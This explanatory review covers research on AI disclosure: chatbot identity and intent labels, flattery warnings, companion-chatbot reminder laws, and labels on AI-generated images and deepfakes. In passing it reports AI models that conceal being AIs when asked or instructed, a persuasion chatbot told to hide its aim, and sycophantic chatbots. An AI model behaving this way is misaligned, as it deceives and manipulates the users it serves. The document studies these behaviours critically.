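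In games that Dvorak and colleagues ran, players who could let ChatGPT decide for them did so about 40% of the time, especially when the other player would not find out.

A firm might lose more trust when people learn about its AI from others than when it discloses the AI itself. Choi and Zo (2026), in *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses*, asked 60 people to imagine learning about an AI either from the system or from other people. Those who imagined learning from other people reported a greater loss of trust and a stronger sense of betrayal. This evidence is preliminary and comes from an imagined scenario, and it gives firms a reason to disclose only if they expect somebody to find out.

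Customers are unlikely to learn by asking that they are talking to a machine. *RealityTest* gave 784 people from 49 countries situations in which they might be talking to an AI and asked what they would say next to find out. They asked directly in only 31% of their replies. Many other replies were indirect questions, such as whether the other party was married, and 37% contained no clear attempt to find out. In dating scenarios, people may have avoided the question because it could offend a real match.

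Asking directly whether the other party is an AI often fails as well. The researchers put such questions to six speech models playing roles such as a customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. The models' answers disclosed that they were AIs between 10% and 57% of the time. A firm can also instruct a model to hide that it is an AI, as Gausen and colleagues' tests showed. It is therefore quite easy for a firm to avoid disclosure, and the customers who most need to know may never ask.

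### The right to know, even at a cost

Those who defend disclosure as a right argue that people are entitled to decide whom or what they deal with, and that hiding the machine takes that decision away. This argument doesn't depend on whether disclosure improves sales, cooperation or even people's judgement. A woman who cannot pay her electricity bill may want to tell a person about it, even if a machine would offer the same payment plan. If she would have hung up on a machine, a company that hides it keeps her on the line by letting her believe she is talking to a person.

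Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, takes a moderate version of this view. *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019) reports that he hopes for a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Talal Rahwan, who led the cooperation experiment, declined to take an ethical position but said a blanket policy "may not always be optimal for all objectives".

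That objection alone does not defeat a right, because respecting most rights means giving something up. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues offer a better reply, based on the same respect for people's choices. People might value smooth cooperation enough to agree in advance that machines may hide what they are in certain settings. They could not give permission call by call, because asking for it would reveal that the caller was a machine. But they could consent to a general policy, as orchestras did when they put musicians behind a screen so that juries could not judge them by their sex.

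An orchestra's jury knows about the screen and gains from it by hiring better players. But a customer on a sales call has not agreed to the concealment, and the party hiding the information profits from it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that blind auditions also made hiring fairer to the musicians, whereas nobody owes a machine fairness. The reply could therefore justify concealment where the people affected had really chosen it, but not where a firm chose it for them.

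A company could compromise, without lying to anyone, by telling people that some of its callers are AIs but not which ones. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, people who did not know whether they faced a human or an AI behaved as they did with humans, and their earnings did not fall. But in Jiang and colleagues' second study, the players without icons had received this kind of general notice, and they judged the bots less accurately than the players who could see which was which.

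## Labels and reminders on chatbots that users already know are machines

People who open a chatbot app usually know they will be talking to a machine, so a label saying so tells them nothing new. It might still help by reminding them just as the chatbot starts to influence them. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested this in live conversations, one about politics and one about personal quarrels.

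### A campaign chatbot with the EU's label

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. The experiment ran in the last week of July, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Each person answered three questions about one of 60 policy proposals, and their answers gave a support score from 0 to 100. They then chatted for two to six rounds and answered the same questions again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to argue for the proposal using facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

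The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group saw a plain chat window. Before chatting, the second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". They then saw banners above and below the messages that repeated the disclosure throughout the chat.

The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure stated the position the chatbot would argue for, contained the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which group each person was in, so it could not adapt its arguments to the group.

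| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position | Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | Openly disagreed during the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points | 98% | 7.1% |
| Identity label | 13.1 points | 99% | 7.5% |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points | 99% | 15.5% |

The chatbot was as persuasive with the identity label as without it. Disclosing its intent and instructions cut its influence roughly in half.

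### How to show that a label does almost nothing

An ordinary significance test can't show that the identity label was useless, because a small study of an effective label could also find no significant difference if its estimate was too imprecise. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes a meaningful effect until the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, they set limits of 3.7 points in either direction, then checked whether the results could rule out a larger effect.

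The method uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is above −3.7 points and the other to show that it is below +3.7. With a 5% threshold for each, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits. The estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The interval is therefore 0.06 ± 1.645 × 1.23, or about −2.0 to 2.1, which is well within the limits. If the standard error had been 5 points, the interval would have been −8.2 to 8.3, and the label could have halved the chatbot's influence without the study detecting it.

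The estimate is smaller than the half-point gap in the table because it adjusts for where people started. The group with the identity label began 1.7 points lower than the group with no label. In the researchers' model, each point lower at the start goes with about 0.3 points more movement, so the lower start accounts for the half-point gap.

Setting the limits at 3.7 points was a judgement, and a regulator might disagree with it because 3.7 points is nearly 30% of the chatbot's effect. But the interval is narrower than the limits, and the largest reduction in persuasion it includes is about 2 points, or a sixth of the effect. Similar tests ruled out all but small effects on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it.

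Of the people who saw only the identity label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards. That figure may be slightly too high, because 29.5% of the people who saw no label also remembered one. If the people who missed the label guessed at the same rate, about 97% noticed it. But nearly everyone in the unlabelled group had also worked out that they were talking to an AI, probably from its polished and very well-informed messages. The label therefore passed the first four steps for almost everyone but changed nothing, because people already knew what it disclosed.

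### When people think the chatbot is a person

Researchers have to mislead some people about the AI to find out whether knowing about it matters. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, some other belief that experts reject. A GPT-4o chatbot then argued against the belief for two rounds with 955 people. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert".

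Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Whether people thought the arguments came from an AI or an expert made no significant difference. However, in their comments at the end, 21% of the expert group suspected an AI, while 45% clearly referred to a human and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

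Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used much the same method and found a large difference. Their participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot, which the researchers introduced either as an AI or as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when people thought they were debating an AI and by 13 when they thought it was a human. It barely changed in a control group.

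Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people might be less defensive with a machine. But people found the AI less neutral, and this perception accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in a statistical analysis. The researchers suggest that health matters more to people than most conspiracy theories do, and that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study.

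Part of the gap may also come from the analysis. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They were similar to the remaining participants in age, education and starting beliefs, but may have been more suspicious in general. Removing suspicious people from only one group would make the supposed human look more persuasive. Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis.

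The chatbot was correcting false beliefs about a disease, and people who knew it was an AI kept more of those beliefs. Even if the gap is real, it does not clearly favour labels.

### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the intent disclosure gave people new information and reduced the shift in attitudes by 6.8 points compared with the identity label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 proposals, which came from both the left and the right.

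Only 79% of the people who saw the intent disclosure recalled it, so the average may understate its effect on those who took it in. If it did nothing for the others, its effect can be estimated by dividing the average difference by the difference in recall between the two labelled groups. That gives 6.66 ÷ 0.777, or about 8.6 points. (The 6.66 comes from a slightly simpler model.)

People who saw the label were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they looked harder for flaws in its case. About twice as many openly disagreed with it as among people who saw no label, but reported anger did not rise significantly. Those who saw the label also wrote slightly more messages, so shorter conversations don't explain why the chatbot lost influence. But everyone had to complete at least two rounds, and on a real campaign's website some people would presumably read the label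 and leave.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support penalties against it more strongly, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. Labeling the chatbot as an AI had no such effect. A campaign therefore risks little by admitting that its chatbot is an AI, but has a good reason to avoid describing what the chatbot is for.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give several reasons for caution. They tested one model and one style of persuasion, on proposals they picked because an earlier study found people easy to persuade about them. People may also stop paying attention to such disclosures after seeing many, as they did with browser warnings. The card combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its order to conceal the goal, so the experiment can't show which part worked. The order may have mattered a great deal, because most people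 would be put off to learn that a chatbot had been told to hide its aim. An openly persuasive chatbot would have no such order to disclose.

Outside an experiment, users have to rely on the honesty of whoever writes an intent disclosure. The researchers quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but a campaign could call its chatbot a policy information service. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. Auditors would need to see the chatbot's instructions. Even those might not be enough, because a developer can train a model to favour a product without mentioning it there.

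It is also unclear whether the disclosure improved anyone's judgement. It made people more resistant to the chatbot, but the experiment did not test whether they resisted its bad arguments more than its good ones. They had some reason to be wary, because in the earlier study that supplied the persuasion instructions, 62% of GPT-4o's factual claims were accurate when it used this fact-heavy style, compared with 78% under other instructions.

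*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* illustrates how such wariness can spread beyond a single conversation. In that study, people talked to a chatbot about a misconception, and some first received a message that the model was politically biased. The stronger of two such messages lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and slightly reduced their general trust in AI chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise point out that a government that used a chatbot to inform people, and disclosed this aim, might lose some of its audience's goodwill.

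### Warning people about flattery

Warnings have been much less effective for flattering chatbots, which agree with users, than for the campaign chatbot, which tried to change people's minds. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on personal quarrels, the identity label had no detectable effect, and a warning about possible flattery lowered trust without reliably reducing the chatbot's influence. They also tested a stronger warning, which added that flattery had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

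Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral character by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and trust in its competence by 0.11. People also found it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. Mentioning the harm to relationships made little difference to these effects. Neither warning changed how much people felt the chatbot understood, accepted and cared about them.

The null result on how people saw their quarrels is less certain than the one for the EU's label. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The 95% confidence intervals for the two warnings extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right, so a small but useful effect is still possible. The evidence against a useful effect on willingness to repair the quarrel is stronger, at least for the banner that mentioned harm,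 because its interval extends only to an improvement of 0.09.

The experiment also had no comparison group using a chatbot that didn't flatter. Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that flattery makes people less willing to reconcile, so it is unclear how much of that effect the warnings had to remove here.

Several differences could explain why the political disclosure worked so much better. It stated as fact what the chatbot had been instructed to do, while the flattery banner warned only of something that might happen. People also had to spend ten seconds on the disclosure card. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves.

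People also find it easier to argue with somebody who disagrees with them. A woman who learns that a campaign's chatbot is designed to change her mind can look for flaws in its argument. This is harder when the chatbot supports her in a quarrel with her sister, because she has to question her own position.

A fairer comparison would show people a card with the flattering chatbot's real instructions before the chat, so they knew it would treat their actions as justified whatever they had done. Ibrahim and colleagues instead suggest improving the chatbot, for example by having it ask questions that help people think through their situation before it validates them.

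New York is regulating chatbots' behaviour towards children directly. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits flattery, among other features, in AI companions for under-18s. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). The law firm Fox Rothschild lists other banned features, including output that suggests the AI is human or has a relationship with the user. Companies will have to remove these features or establish that a user is an adult, and the line between encouragement and flattery is unclear.

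### Reminder laws for companion chatbots

Companies design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or confidant in an ongoing relationship. On some apps, such as Character.AI, users design the character themselves, so they almost certainly know it is artificial. Legislators have nevertheless made disclosure that the chatbot is an AI one of the main protections for these users.

New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), covers users of every age. An operator must give a clear notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The notice only has to state that "the user is not communicating with a human". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's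 *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

California's law is narrower. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an operator must tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if it would mislead a reasonable person into believing it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and advises companies that they may want to disclose anyway. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, then remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required reminders every three hours for all users, according to a previous analysis by the committee.

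For adults, California requires a notice only where someone might not know the chatbot is an AI, while New York requires one regardless. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027. All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and some require repeated notices (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Washington's law also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from telling any user that they are human.

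The three-hour rule's repeated reminders reach mainly the heaviest users. Someone in New York who chats for 50 minutes every evening gets only the first notice each day. Someone who chats without a break from six in the evening until one in the morning gets notices at six, nine and midnight. The heaviest users may be the people who most need to be interrupted, but they may also be the people a reminder is most likely to hurt.

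### Could a reminder hurt a lonely user?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, made this objection in an opinion paper in February 2026, arguing that the laws rest on a mistaken idea of why people get attached to chatbots. In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots knew they were talking to a machine and formed strong attachments anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

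Later research on teenagers supports them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined how users described their AI companions. Users valued the comfort and the chance to rehearse relationships, but some also reported emotional dependence and trouble with schoolwork and friendships. Users could feel guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

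Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminding users that a chatbot is a machine could strengthen their attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer, so the reminder could lead users to confide more and feel closer to the chatbot.

The other danger they describe is distress. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier when reminded that it is not a person. Campos-Castillo raised a more serious possibility in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), that a vulnerable user might consider suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. This case shows that the thought can occur, but not that a reminder would prompt it.

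The argument about confiding is open to doubt, because a small experiment found the reverse. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, even though most suspected that both were chatbots. If this holds more widely, a reminder would make people confide less. But the questions were about everyday matters such as work and health, and people may well prefer to tell a machine things they are ashamed of.

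Supporters can argue for reminders without claiming that users mistake chatbots for people. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human". On this view, a reminder works by interrupting a growing attachment, even if it contains no new information. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, argues for repeated reminders because one notice is not enough for products whose business model depends on long, frequent and intimate conversations. Neuroscience News reports that researchers who studied chatbot addiction also suggest that reminders within the chat could help.

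The argument that reminders help by interrupting users is a better defence than the argument that users need to be told they are talking to an AI. It also fits the evidence from browsers, where interrupting warnings changed behaviour even when people did not understand them. But if the interruption is what helps, the notice doesn't need to mention AI. California's prompt to take a break might work just as well alone, without reminding a lonely person that the companion isn't human.

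### How little anyone has measured

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, but their account of the harms also rests on indirect evidence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says it is unclear how effective California's safeguards will be or how effective the law requires them to be. The most relevant experiments tested a label in one conversation, not reminders over weeks or months.

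In *Beyond the Assigned Label*, Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 187 people to use a mental-health chatbot either labelled as an AI or without that label. The label made no significant difference to how empathetic people found the chatbot, how satisfied they were or how much they felt the session had helped. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that this does not prove labels are harmless, because they did not check whether the label had changed what people believed they were talking to.

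The study was also too small to settle the matter. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between them would be about 0.29 standard deviations either way, which is larger than any change in trust that Ibrahim and colleagues detected. The label's relation to perceived empathy varied with how accepting of AI participants had been beforehand, so an average close to zero could hide some users who minded the label and others who did not. The participants came from an online survey panel and took part in a single session, so few are likely to have had the kind of attachment that the reminder laws are about.

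*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* cites an experiment in which all participants received supportive messages written by an AI but randomly labeled as coming from a human or an AI. They rated the messages as more empathetic when the label credited a human. A reminder might therefore make a companion chatbot's replies less comforting, which could be good for a teenager who has stopped seeing friends but could hurt a widower who has no one else to talk to.

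A proper trial would randomly assign users of companion chatbots to an identity reminder, a prompt to take a break or neither, and follow them for several months. It could measure how long they spend with the chatbot, how lonely they feel and how often they see other people. A few thousand users might be enough to detect changes in those outcomes, but not in the worst harm that critics fear. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would have a severe crisis during the trial without reminders, and two in 1,000 with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each of the two groups being compared. The companies that run the apps are best placed to organise a trial that large, but they could not run it in New York, where the law requires them to give every user the reminder.

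## "AI-generated" labels on posts, images and messages

People on social media often can't tell which pictures are AI-generated, so a label there can give them information that a label on a chatbot doesn't. But the label doesn't show whether the accompanying story is true, since a true story can have an AI illustration and a false one can have a real photograph of some other event. Many people still use the label to judge whether the story is true.

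### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how content was made, while a harm label warns that it may mislead people. Software can attach a process label whenever it recognises an AI image, but a harm label requires somebody to check the content's claims. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on 7,579 Americans in two survey experiments in late 2023.

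Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some saw the post alone, and others saw it with a small banner underneath. They said how likely they were to share it, like it or comment on it. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, but only the effect of "Manipulated" differed significantly from that of "AI-generated". In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Neither of the label's two statements made the other more effective.

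Participants also rated the AI labels the most helpful for understanding how the content was made, which is the purpose of a process label. But on average they said that every label had also helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even though "AI-generated" describes only how it was made. They reached the right conclusion only because every image in the experiment was misleading. This is also the main limit on the results, because testing whether people can tell true claims from false ones requires both kinds.

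### Why an argument survives its label

Labels on written arguments have had much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference.

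Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. But the two groups' support for the policies after reading differed by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even the largest reduction within that interval would be less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people found the message or whether they intended to share it.

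A human byline may make a message slightly more persuasive. People who saw the AI label changed their views 1.04 points less than those who thought a human expert had written the message, or 1.82 points less excluding anyone who disbelieved the label. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. Most disclosure laws would leave human writing unlabelled, so comparing the AI label with no label better indicates their effect. The comparison with a human byline is more relevant to cases where someone lies about who wrote a message.

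The difference between pictures and arguments probably explains much of the gap between these results and Wittenberg and colleagues'. The reasons for paying student athletes are equally good or bad whoever wrote them, and readers can weigh them for themselves. A picture of a politician being arrested is evidence only if a camera took it, so the label removes the main reason to believe it. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected any factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people held firm views, so their participants had little reason to resist being persuaded.

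A label can also change what people think of a text without changing what they think of its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It didn't change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

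Wang and colleagues drew participants from a random sample of British addresses, while most of the other experiments used volunteers from online panels. The small loss of perceived accuracy is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the sample. The result on support is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not ask about support before people read the article. If the article did not persuade anyone, the label could not have made it less persuasive.

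Gallegos and colleagues found that their label did not reduce perceived accuracy. This may be because the label used the term "expert AI model", which sounds more reliable than "ChatGPT".

### Can people tell true posts from false ones?

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran the experiment on true and false claims mentioned earlier in the summary by *Unspectacular Feed*. They recruited 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. In a third group, a third of the posts were labelled wrongly, with some AI images unlabelled and some photographs labelled as AI.

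The researchers thought labels might work in one of three ways. Labels might make people think harder about every post, or only about the labeled ones. Or people might simply take a label to mean that a claim was false and a missing label to mean that it was true.

The results are consistent with people simply relying on the label. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But labels also made people doubt true claims with AI images and accept more false claims with human-made ones. Labels did not affect how people judged true claims with human-made images.

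Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true from false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a statistic from signal detection theory. If a person accepts a share *H* of the true claims and a share *F* of the false ones, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means that the person accepts true and false claims equally often. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them.

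Participants were reluctant to accept claims in general, and the labels did not change that. Combining the average reluctance with the two values of *d′* implies that a typical person accepted about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. Discernment, measured as the gap between those rates, therefore fell from roughly 17 percentage points to 15, a small drop that was only just statistically significant.

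In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), Höltervennhoff says that labels make people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The claim about accuracy is right, but the data don't show more caution overall. People seem to have believed posts with labels less and posts without them more.

The labels had almost no chance of helping in this experiment because half the true claims and half the false ones had AI images, which made the two shares in the first section's formula, *f* and *t*, equal.

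How closely the experiment matches a real feed is debatable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true claims with realistic AI images on fact-checking websites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. This doesn't prove that true posts with such images are rare, because fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods. But most news agencies do not yet illustrate articles with realistic AI images. If news claims with these images are still more likely to be false, people who doubt them for that reason will be right more often than they were in the experiment. They will be right less often as ordinary publishers start using AI images and liars learn to avoid the labels.

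In one experiment, 433 participants rated the credibility of eight Chinese social media posts about health, four true and four false, all written with GPT-4. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red line at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false ones. The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective but cold. If so, a label would make false factual claims sound more authoritative and good explanations less convincing.

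A simpler explanation may be that the label only made people less sure of their own judgement, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had picked true posts that a test group found credible and false posts that it did not, so this would lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones. Under either explanation, the label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. But the study used only four false posts, all about food or health, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

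### What happens to the posts without a label

An implied authenticity effect occurs when labels on some content make people more willing to believe unlabeled content. Nobody can label every AI image, so labeling some of them might make people more likely to believe the fakes that were missed.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested 877 people in Germany. Participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts and said whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six pictures were authentic news photographs, and fact-checkers had exposed the other six as AI-made or AI-altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three randomly chosen AI pictures carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

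Either label lowered belief in the picture that carried it by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the groups that saw labels, belief in pictures without a label rose by 1.9 points, about a fifth of the direct effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a rise of 2.4 points for authentic photographs and 1.1 points for unlabeled AI pictures, though the latter was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the effect differs between the two kinds of picture.

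Supporters and critics of labels could both cite this experiment. Participants as a whole got better at telling real events from invented ones, but some fakes may have become more credible because other pictures were labeled. Average belief in the AI pictures, labeled and unlabeled combined, fell by about 4 points, while belief in the real photographs rose by 2.4, so discernment improved by about 6 points.

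The two experiments disagree largely because of where the labels went:

| Experiment | False claims with a label | True claims with a label | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | All, in the labelled groups | No true claims shown | Cannot be measured |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Half | Half | Fell by about 2 points |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Half | None | Rose by about 6 points |

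The earlier formula can include the implied authenticity effect. Suppose a label lowers belief in a post that carries it by *d* points, and the presence of labels raises belief in every other post by *s* points. Average belief in true claims then changes by −*dt* + *s*(1 − *t*), and average belief in false claims by −*df* + *s*(1 − *f*). Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in discernment:

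(*d* + *s*) × (*f* − *t*)

With the German figures, *d* + *s* is about 11. If 50% of false claims and 20% of true ones carry labels, discernment rises by 3.3 points. If liars avoid the labels and honest publishers use them, so that 10% of false claims and 30% of true ones are labeled, discernment falls by 2.2 points.

So the implied authenticity effect adds to the benefit of labels when they fall mostly on false claims, and to the damage when they fall mostly on true ones. This assumes that true and false posts without labels get the same boost, which the German data cannot confirm. Even when the effect helps on average, a convincing fake without a label can still deceive some people.

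The effect also depends on what people are judging. The authentic photographs used in Germany all showed real events, so people were right to trust them more. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, some genuine photographs had false captions, and people who saw labels elsewhere in the feed believed those captions more often. AI labels don't flag recycled or misleadingly cropped photographs, which remain a common form of misinformation.

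Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi saw no such spillover when they labelled news headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues on fact-checkers' warnings, in which the boost to unmarked headlines was about a third as large as the warnings' direct effect. Adding a "Verified" mark to checked headlines removed the boost, because readers no longer took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story. A "human-made" label might do the same for pictures, but it would also appear on genuine photographs with false captions.

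### Deepfakes that persuade people who know they are fake

Even a correct label that people notice and believe may not undo the effect of what they have seen. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments in which people watched a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, of an invented person confessing to wrongdoing. In the first two experiments, the person was a local official who admitted taking a bribe, and in the third, a vegan influencer who admitted eating meat.

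The second experiment had 275 participants and is the most informative, because it included an unfaked version of the video with an actor and a control version in which background noise covered the confession. Some people first read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that this video was one. They then rated the official's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average ratings were:

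| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

People who saw the control video gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's influence, though this percentage is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The effect is large compared with most in this section.

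Most participants relied on the deepfake to some extent despite the specific warning. They included people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake, so for them the warning failed at the last of the five steps.

The right-hand column shows the opposite danger. When the researchers wrongly warned people that the real video was a deepfake, its guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A guilty official could benefit in the same way by getting a genuine recording labeled a deepfake. The general warning worked about as well against the deepfake as the specific one did, but it also made people doubt the real video.

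Participants may not have been as irrational as this sounds. The official, the bribe and the video were all invented for the experiment, and participants had little information besides the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had been asked to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), gave participants more information. The 1,250 participants, all in Britain, read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false, so the warning was both a process label and a harm label. It substantially lowered the guilt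 score participants gave the politician, but the score was still higher than among people who never saw the video.

The scoring may exaggerate the remaining effect. Half of the guilt score came from written answers, which counted as −3 if they did not mention the politician, 0 if they mentioned him with doubt and 3 if they blamed him. Somebody who wrote that the accusation was unconfirmed therefore scored higher than somebody who had never heard it. This mixes remembering the accusation with believing it, though either might harm a politician. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a candidate's reputation.

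### Likes, comments and shares

To stop misleading pictures from spreading, a label has to change what people share as well as what they believe. Wittenberg and colleagues found that a plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. In their first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI, such as "Manipulated" and "False", did make people less willing to share and like a post. People share things because they are funny or beautiful, and a post can still be funny or beautiful with an AI label on it.

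Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* summarises an experiment with 911 people in which labels helped them recognise AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment or share. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found longer, more detailed labels more transparent, but their engagement stayed the same.

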